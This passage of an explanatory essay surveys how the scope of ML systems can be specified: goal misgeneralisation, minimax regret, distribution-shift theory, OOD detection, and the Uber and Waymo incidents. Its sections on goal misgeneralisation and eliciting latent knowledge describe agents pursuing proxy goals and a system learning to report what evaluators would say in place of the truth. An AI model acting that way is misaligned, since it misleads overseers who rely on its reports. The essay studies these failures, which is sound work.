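"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training has to be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there has to be a proxy, a different goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may learn the intended goal, depending on its inductive bias.

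In another of their mazes, it is less clear what counts as a mistake. During training, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line. In the test, it could choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designer wanted lines, but not if the designer wanted yellow things. The designer may not have thought about which they wanted, and the training reward was the same for either goal.

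Reading an agent's rules may reveal such a problem. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy, its rule for choosing actions, was a readable decision tree. The agent had learned to avoid lava and reach a goal in a single fixed environment. The researchers could tell from the tree that the agent had not learned the general task, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, though, getting stuck is closer to lacking a skill than to competently pursuing the wrong goal.

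### Searching for the levels that matter

Langosco and colleagues knew which levels to add because they had set up the proxy goal themselves. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that would find such levels without anyone specifying the proxy. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can score as high as possible on the proxy goal there and still do badly on the true goal.

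Standard training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and one level in a hundred is distinguishing. An agent that fails every distinguishing level but plays all the others perfectly loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and a run that stops within 0.01 of it may well produce this agent.

The alternative starts from regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent gets. For a policy π in a level θ, where *V* is the expected reward:

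$$\text{regret}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and training adjusts the agent to make that regret as small as possible. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary will keep choosing those levels. If training comes close enough to the minimax solution, the agent will provably be close to optimal for the true goal on any mix of the available levels.

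In experiments, regret-based training helped, but less than the theory predicted. In a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, standard training produced goal misgeneralisation until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods still worked when only 1% did, and some worked below that. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because its estimate of the best possible reward was wrong.

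The theorem also assumes that it is possible to train on distinguishing levels and that the reward in them reflects the true goal. If no available level puts the cheese outside the corner, the adversary has no distinguishing level to choose. One method could overcome this, but only when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it edit levels in ways that could create distinguishing ones. Whoever builds the level generator therefore decides which differences the agent can learn about. Providing suitable levels is easy for a maze, because a program can move the cheese and still know where it is. A hospital would need X-rays that vary in the right ways and someone who can say what each one shows.

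### Earlier goals leave traces

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history could predict its goals in new situations. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one training stage, and another 96 had a second stage with a red or black goal. Brown and Young then tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, running 100 mazes per pair for each agent and recording which object the agent reached first. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

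Training did not require the agents to choose sensibly between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two objects' scores set the probability that the agent would choose one over the other. Scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

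The agents' choices also depended on their earlier training. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the agent learned less about the new shape. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences. Brown and Young's simple model of how such preferences develop also predicted the behaviour of agents from types of training it had not been fitted to.

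So training histories can be informative even when the last round of training data is not. But these results come from small agents in toy mazes and do not yet establish general rules. Shape usually mattered more than colour here, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line.

### What behaviour can reveal

If nobody knows a system's training history, an observer might try to predict what it will do by watching it for long enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this could succeed under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, and chooses whatever that model predicts will give the best result on average. In the training environment, its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct. The observer also knows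 those effects and can measure how well each decision turns out.

Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, where blood pressure also affects the outcome. Hospitals then consider using it for patients on a second drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues constructed two causal models that agree on everything observed in training but disagree about these new patients. Working through their equations gives the following chances of a good outcome:

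| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment B for the new patients, and one with the second would choose A. Watching the system treat the original patients could not reveal which model it had.

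An agent's past behaviour sometimes allows an observer to rule out a decision. This is easier if the change is precisely known and the new condition was already common in training, or if the observer has seen the agent in several environments. But Bellot and colleagues proved that past behaviour cannot rule out any decision if all anyone knows is that something about a variable will change. For example, an observer might know only that patients at the next hospital will be different. Data about those patients can help if the system also has access to the data.

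An observer will find it harder to predict the agent's behaviour if the agent has learned a proxy goal, as in CoinRun. The observer can still make some predictions if they know that the proxy and the measured outcome are closely related in training. Without any such knowledge, they can't infer anything about the agent's choices outside training.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether feedback can train a system to report honestly what it believes, even on questions that people cannot check. Suppose engineers train a system to judge whether code is correct, and every label they give is right. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what an engineer would say. These two policies give the same answers until the system is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to notice.

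A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training condition. The code example is ambiguous in this sense. Fine-tuning data for a language model can be too, as can a set of parentheses puzzles that a network can solve either by matching or by counting. Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, a training method that relies only on behaviour may produce the system that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern that the system can learn, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator.

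The first result shows what may happen but not how likely it is. It applies to training methods that do not favour any of the systems that perform equally well, so a method with a bias towards honesty could still succeed. The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee success, much as the clinic's 12 answers could not guarantee the other four. The proofs also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true of very advanced systems. Friedl and colleagues note that, without this assumption, it is hard even to define an honest answer.

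### The contract between people and models

Hospitals have to decide whether to use a classifier without being certain how it will perform on new patients. *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, by Spelda and Stritecky, describes that decision as a contract. Once a model reaches acceptable accuracy on its test data, people treat the result as permission to use it elsewhere. But the accuracy carries over only if the new cases are sufficiently like the old ones, and people, rather than the model, have to predict whether they will be.

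They distinguish between induction by machines and induction by people. The machine extends patterns from its training examples to new inputs. People extend their experience of past environments to new ones, either by predicting that the next environment will be similar or by making the broader claim that a whole range of environments will be. The machine's success outside the test data depends on the human step. For example, someone who takes a classifier from the NIH to Stanford relies on a human judgement that Stanford's images are similar enough to the NIH's.

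Spelda and Stritecky argue that statistical theory can't supply that judgement without circular reasoning, because its guarantees already assume some stable relationship between past and future data. A trial on the new hospital's own X-rays would give a much better basis for the decision, but relying on its result the following year would require another prediction of the same kind.

They therefore give up on proving that a model will be reliable, and settle for showing that people are making the best use of the methods they have. Their proposal, which comes from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, is to keep a record of how well each candidate method has done and to give more weight to the ones that have succeeded. With *m* methods and *n* rounds of results, the combined method's success rate falls behind the best candidate's by at most

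$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

With five methods, that is about 23 percentage points after 100 rounds and about 2 points after 10,000. The guarantee holds however the environment changes, but it only limits how far the combination can fall behind its best member. If all five methods fail at a new hospital, the combination will be useless to patients there even if it does nearly as well as the best of them.

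## Can the scope be written down mathematically?

A hospital rarely knows exactly which cases its classifier will process, but it usually has some information about them, such as a rough estimate of how many children it will treat or a set of unlabelled X-rays from a new site. Theorists have found several ways to express such partial knowledge mathematically, and each comes with a guarantee that holds only if the knowledge is correct.

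### Preparing for the worst distribution in a set

The most direct approach replaces the single unknown distribution *Q* with an ambiguity set *U*, an explicit set of possible deployment distributions. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the model whose worst risk over that set is lowest:

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q \in U}\ R_Q(f)$$

If the real deployment distribution is in *U*, the model's risk in use can't exceed its worst-case value over *U*, but there is no guarantee if the distribution is outside *U*. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must decide how many papers to stock, knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

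Suppose a hospital treats mostly adults and some children, and has two classifiers to choose from. Model A is wrong on 2% of adults and 40% of children. Model B is wrong on 8% of adults and 12% of children. If children make up a share *q* of the patients, A's error rate in per cent is 2 + 38*q* and B's is 8 + 4*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.18. The hospital doesn't know *q*, so it sets an upper limit:

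| Largest share of children in *U* | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.7% | 8.6% | A |
| 30% | 13.4% | 9.2% | B |
| 100% | 40% | 12% | B |

The models and the loss are the same in every row, so only the choice of *U* determines which model is better. Caution can also lead to more errors. If the hospital allows for 30% children, picks B, and then finds that only 5% of its patients are children, B will be wrong on 8.2% of all its patients, while A would have been wrong on 3.9%.

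### The shape and size of the set

In this example, only the share of children varied across *U*. A designer who can't name the relevant groups may instead define *U* as every distribution within a certain distance, or radius, of the training distribution. The result then depends heavily on how the designer measures distance.

One popular family of measures, the *f*-divergences, can compare only distributions over the same cases. As *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) points out, a model trained using these measures is robust only to reweighting of the data already collected. A set of distributions built around the NIH X-rays would contain every moderate reweighting of those X-rays, but none that includes images from a Stanford scanner.

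With the 0-or-1 loss, such a set doesn't even help to choose between A and B. The worst distribution in it shifts as much weight as the radius allows onto the cases the model gets wrong. The worst-case error rate at a given radius therefore depends only on how many training cases the model gets wrong, not on who those patients are. If 5% of the training patients are children, A makes fewer errors, so B can't have a lower worst-case error rate at any radius. The hospital was worried about children in particular, and setting a radius alone can't single them out.

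Wasserstein distances measure how far one would have to move the cases in one distribution to turn it into another. A scope defined with them can include altered images that nobody has collected, but somebody has to choose how to measure the distance between two images.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) built its sets from named groups. One of its datasets contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network's test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

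Their set *U* contained every mixture of the four groups. A mixture's risk is an average of the groups' risks, so the worst mixture is always a single group, and training can concentrate on the group with the highest loss. On a similar dataset of celebrity faces, this made no difference at first because the network had fitted nearly every training image, so no group had much loss left to reduce. The method worked once the researchers added a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly. On the birds, accuracy was then 84.6% for the worst group and 96.6% on average. Ordinary training with the same penalty gave 21.3% for the worst group.

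The researchers could form these groups because they already knew that backgrounds mislead image classifiers. No mixture of the four groups contains a bird on snow.

Choosing a radius is harder than naming groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that many methods set the radius by rule of thumb or even arbitrarily, because the extent of the shift is generally unknown. Its method orders each group's training examples by similarity, holds out the fifth at either end in turn, and keeps the radius that works best for minority groups on the held-out examples. The method in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) enlarges the radius until the worst-case bound covers the losses on a target share of validation batches. Both methods estimate future shifts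 from existing data, so they work only if the next shift resembles differences within those data.

*Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) constructs a set of distributions that contains the true one with any chosen probability below 1. Part of the set's radius covers sampling error, and the rest covers the distance between a new price and the prices a seller has already tried. The second part depends on an assumption about how quickly demand can change with price. Without an assumption of that kind, a radius calculated from the NIH sample would cover only the uncertainty about NIH patients. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) draws this distinction between chance fluctuations in a finite sample and a real change of distribution. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust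 Chance Constraint* (2019) warns that the confidence level may be meaningless if the set is centred on the wrong distribution.

### Using unlabelled data from the new site

Suppose Stanford sends over its X-rays but has no radiologist free to label them. Domain adaptation is the study of how to use labelled data from one source to do well on another, usually with few or no labels from the second. Its best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier *h* from a chosen family, the error at the target site *T* has an upper limit:

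$$\epsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \epsilon_S(h)\ +\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T)\ +\ \lambda$$

The term $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error at the source site *S*, which an ordinary test split can estimate.

The divergence *d*(*S*, *T*) measures how different the two sites' images are, based on how often classifiers in this family disagree with each other. Any two classifiers have a disagreement rate at each site, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs. Estimating it requires images from both sites but no labels. According to *Pseudo-Trilateral Adversarial Training for Domain Adaptive Traversability Prediction* (2023), it replaced a more general distance that nobody could estimate accurately from a finite sample.

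The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family could achieve at the two sites:

$$\lambda = \min_{h'}\big[\epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h')\big]$$

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves this minimum. At the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most *d*/2 higher at the target than at the source. At the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the result.

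You can't estimate λ from unlabelled images. Suppose the two hospitals' images look exactly alike, but the hospitals apply different standards to borderline hearts and so label 15% of images differently. A classifier that is perfect at the source will be wrong on 15% of images at the target. The divergence is zero, so λ accounts for all of the error.

Researchers often assume that λ is tiny. *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace it with the error that one site's labelling rule would make at the other, but calculating that error also requires knowing how the target site labels its images. If Stanford could label even 400 randomly chosen images, the hospital could measure an error rate near 10% directly, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and would not need the bound.

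A large divergence can also make the bound uninformative. Zech and colleagues' networks could tell NIH images from Mount Sinai ones almost without error. For a family that includes such networks, half the divergence is close to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 100%. A classifier might still work at the other hospital if it ignores the differences that identify the hospital.

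A common response is to train a network to convert images into features that look alike at both sites, which makes the divergence small. But this can make λ large. Pneumonia was 33 percentage points more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH ones. If the features had exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier using them would flag the same share of images at each, so its error rates at the two hospitals would add up to at least 33 percentage points. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes an example in which the best combined error was much higher with features trained to look alike than with features from an ordinary pre-trained network.

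In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined what a learner without target labels needs to assume. Similar-looking data and the existence of a classifier that does well at both sites can each fail to help without the other, even when the right label for any given image is the same everywhere.

### Looking for what stays the same

In domain generalisation, a learner gets labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and has to do well in a new one from which it has no data. Researchers hope that a relationship that held in every known environment will also hold in the new one.

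Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this hope into a training rule in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They split a model into a part Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a part *w*, which turns the features into an answer. Training minimises the total risk over all environments *e*, on the condition that the same *w* is the best possible one in each of them:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

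They illustrated it with coloured handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was below five, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicted the label 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A classifier based on colour would average 85% in training and get 10% in the test, while one based on shape would get 75% in both. Colour fails the condition because its reliability changes between the training environments, and shape passes. In the test, a network with ordinary training scored about 17%, and one trained with the new rule scored about 67%.

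The method succeeded because colour matched the label at different rates in the two training environments. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both, it would also have met the condition, and the method could have kept it. Real data can contain many misleading features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that even in a simple linear setting, the method can fail unless there are more environments than dimensions of misleading features.

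Two of the inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, then compared methods of this kind on seven image datasets, each with three to six environments (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Ordinary training on the pooled data, carefully tuned, did about as well as any of the specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that every method has settings to tune, and that an environment used for tuning is no longer unseen. They argued that a method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

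Those experiments used networks that are now old, so they don't show how current models would perform. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) reports that robust and invariant methods have also proved ineffective against real shifts in tabular data, such as spreadsheets.

### Marking what may differ

The theory of transportability, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out in *External Validity* (2014), is about when the result of an experiment in one population carries over to another. In this theory, a person states in advance what stays the same, whereas an invariance method has to discover it from data.

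One method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The analyst marks each variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations, or whose distribution might differ. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that it arises in the same way in both.

One of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples is a trial in Los Angeles whose results officials want to use in New York, where people's ages are different. Suppose age is the only marked variable. Then the effect at each age is the same in both cities, and the officials can reweight the trial's results by New York's ages. Write *z* for age and $do(x)$ for giving the treatment *x*, and let the asterisk stand for New York:

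$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treatment cures 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 80% of the Los Angeles patients are younger, the cure rate there is 14%. If half of the New York patients are younger, the formula predicts a cure rate of 20% there.

Suppose the trial recorded people's language skill instead of their age, and the two cities differ in language skill. If the cities have the same mix of ages but teach languages differently, the Los Angeles result applies to the other city unchanged, and reweighting it by language skill could make it wrong. If language skill differs only because the cities differ in age, the unadjusted result could be wrong. The trial data could be identical in both cases, so the officials have to know why the cities differ.

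Bareinboim and Pearl developed a mechanical procedure that takes a diagram and derives a formula for carrying the result over, whenever the diagram and the available data permit one. If no such formula exists, the procedure detects that too.

Bellot and colleagues showed that two causal models can fit all the data from the original population equally well and still make different predictions about new patients, so those data generally can't determine the diagram. X-rays add another difficulty, because a diagram needs variables such as age, disease and scanner, but a classifier receives only pixels. Castro and colleagues' five kinds of shift correspond roughly to markers in different places on the diagram, but someone who knows the hospital has to identify which apply.

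### Refusing cases from outside

If nobody can say what the new cases will be like, the system might still be able to recognise them and abstain. Out-of-distribution detection attempts this. The detector learns only from in-distribution cases, then has to sort a mixture of in-distribution and out-of-distribution ones.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any algorithm can learn out-of-distribution detection in general. They call detection learnable over a collection of situations if a single algorithm approaches the best available detector in each of them as its training data grow. They proved that detection is not learnable over all possible situations, for any family containing at least two different detectors.

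Part of the difficulty is that cases from inside and outside the scope can overlap. An X-ray of a tall 16-year-old might come from the adult clinic where the detector was trained or from a children's hospital. The detector should accept the X-ray if nearly all the cases it receives in use come from the clinic, and refuse it if nearly all come from the children's hospital. The training data contain only clinic cases, so they can't show what proportion will come from each place.

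Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem, because foreign cases might still fall in the gaps that any finite set of examples leaves. For ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays technically meet that condition, but there are far too many possible images for this to help much in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

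An extra assumption can change the answer. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) assume that every foreign case lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only cases within τ of a training example will then never accept a foreign case, and with enough examples it will refuse few familiar ones. If the familiar cases also fit within a region of known size, one can say in advance how many examples are enough. Chemists rely on a similar assumption about distance when they state an applicability domain, the range of compounds for which they trust a model. The designer still has to supply τ and a measure of distance for which the assumption is true.

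Most practical detectors start from a trained classifier rather than from such an assumption. They flag an input if its internal features lie far from those of the training data or if the classifier is unsure of its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither sign shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

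One network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Telling those three classes apart did not require features that separate dogs from cats, so the network's features for the two almost entirely overlapped. A detector that used distance between features to flag the dogs as unfamiliar scored an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Uncertainty was no better as a general guide. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with several uncertainty measures, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. The models were also uncertain about many familiar images because these showed more than one kind of object.

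The obvious repairs have similar limits. One is to add an "anything else" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Another repair trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of outside images. This improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of images the classifier was supposed to handle. Larger models trained on more data did better. In one hard comparison, though, Li and colleagues estimated that even with the largest model's features, no detector could reach an AUC of 0.95.

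One might instead train a model of how probable each input is under the training distribution and refuse the improbable ones. But whether an input is foreign depends on how probable it is under the foreign distribution as well. By Bayes' rule, what matters is the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{outside})}{p(x \mid \text{inside})}$$

and training data from inside supply only the denominator. To know the numerator, somebody has to say what "outside" looks like.

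Li and colleagues' evidence is about particular kinds of detector, and Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors work reasonably well on a number of benchmarks. Abstaining can also be the wrong aim. A hospital that buys a classifier for its own new scanner wants correct answers on the new images, and a detector that flagged them all would make the classifier useless. A detector that looks at one image at a time also can't detect a change in prevalence, because if pneumonia becomes rarer, each X-ray still looks like one from the training data.

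### What someone still has to supply

Each method replaces the open scope with a different object, and a person has to provide it:

| Approach | What someone must supply | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust optimisation | A set of possible distributions | A month with more children than the set allows |
| Domain adaptation | Grounds for thinking that λ is small | Labels from the new site |
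| Invariance | Environments that differ in the right ways | One more environment where the relationship fails |
| Transportability | A causal diagram with markers | An unmarked variable that turns out to behave differently |
| Detection | An assumption about where foreign cases lie | A foreign case that the detector accepts |

This helps when people know more about the new object than about the scope, or can check it more easily. The hospital choosing between A and B narrowed a broad question about which patients it might see to whether children could ever make up more than about 18% of them. An administrator can answer that from appointment records, and doesn't need the exact figure if it is far from 18%. Rough answers can also be good enough in practice. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) bases its ambiguity set on estimates of how likely each input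 is to shift, and the resulting models still did well when those estimates were imprecise.

A mathematical description of the scope is much less clearly an improvement when it is as obscure as what it replaces. Few people could say whether Stanford's data lies within a Wasserstein radius of 0.3 from the NIH's. A designer who picks that number anyway can show the hospital a theorem and a worst-case figure, but the guarantee rests on a guess. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) warns that people can use such methods to justify overly cautious policies, or to hide a badly specified model, if they choose the tolerance without validation or expertise. Partial knowledge of the shift can still be useful. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that robust optimisation has an advantage over a rival method when the designer knows how large the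 shift will be but not its direction, because the radius limits the shift's size without specifying its direction.

Freiesleben and Grote make such choices open to challenge by proposing that a claim of robustness should specify what is to stay stable, what may change, over what range, and how much deterioration is tolerable. "This classifier is robust" specifies only the first. "Its error rate will rise by no more than two percentage points on any of these four scanners" specifies all four, and an auditor with the scanners could prove it wrong.

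None of these methods lets a designer plan for a difference that nobody has thought to represent, such as the gift attack on KataGo before anyone found it.

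## How do engineers, doctors and regulators set a scope?

Carmakers, chemists and makers of medical devices often have to state where people may use a system before anyone can describe every case that will arise. They usually write the statement in ordinary words with a few numbers, and rely on someone to notice if it is wrong.

### The operational design domain

An automated car has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. The US Department of Transportation introduced the idea in a 2016 policy and asked makers to define a speed range, types of road, a geographic area and environmental conditions such as weather. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives a fuller checklist under three headings: scenery, environmental conditions, and "dynamic elements" such as other traffic.

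The ODD also determines what a claim of automation means. On the automation scale from the engineering body SAE International, a Level 4 car does all the driving and doesn't need a person ready to take over, but only inside its ODD.

Some limits are easy to enforce. A car can stay within a permitted area by checking its position against a map, which avoids most of the difficulty that detectors have in recognising unfamiliar X-rays. A limit such as "no heavy rain" is harder to enforce because a person or a system has to judge when rain becomes heavy.

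### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such crashes for the US government.

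Uber had restricted its tests around Tempe to mapped routes that avoided highways, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It allowed testing at night. The software would engage only on a mapped route, and the operator in the driving seat was responsible for the other limits. The car was within all of Uber's limits when it approached Herzberg, travelling on its route at about 45 mph on a dry road with street lighting.

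The software sorted each object into a class and gave it a likely goal. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, although the software could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and could track their movement. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian:

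| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |

None of these predictions put her in the car's path. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road.

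The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in a little over two seconds at that speed. By the time the software recognised an imminent collision, braking within the limits could no longer prevent it. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to step in.

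The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber relied on the operator to handle cases its software couldn't, but had done too little to make sure she was watching.

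Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own assessment of a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a situation nobody has listed.

An ODD can exclude a road or a snowstorm because the operator can keep the car away from it. But people may cross in the wrong place on any road the ODD includes, so it can't exclude them.

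### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in response to a media report and announced it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

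Waymo explained the problem in a December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

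A self-driving car should get out of the way of a city bus that is trying to pull out, but not of a school bus with its stop arm extended. Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) included streets with school buses, so a better list of streets would not have helped. The rule about getting out of the way needed its own limit, because it had come to apply to cases it was never meant for.

Waymo reported that its own monitoring picked up the first known event, also on 22 September, and that its engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD) to review recordings from its buses' stop-arm cameras. Bus drivers had not reported any Waymo violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late November the district had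 counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road.

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The Austin school district also wanted Waymo to narrow the scope of its service by keeping its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done this or planned to. Waymo believed that its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district was still making the request in mid-January, when it had counted 24 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

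One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

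In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That could be true even if incidents had become much rarer, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year had passed since. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't work out the rate.

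Waymo did narrow its scope in response to a different problem. After its cars drove into freeway work zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026, it restricted freeway driving and kept operating on surface streets while it worked on a fix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). Freeways are easy to mark on a map and a taxi service can manage without them, whereas avoiding school buses would have meant stopping service during the morning and afternoon school runs.

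### The applicability domain in chemistry

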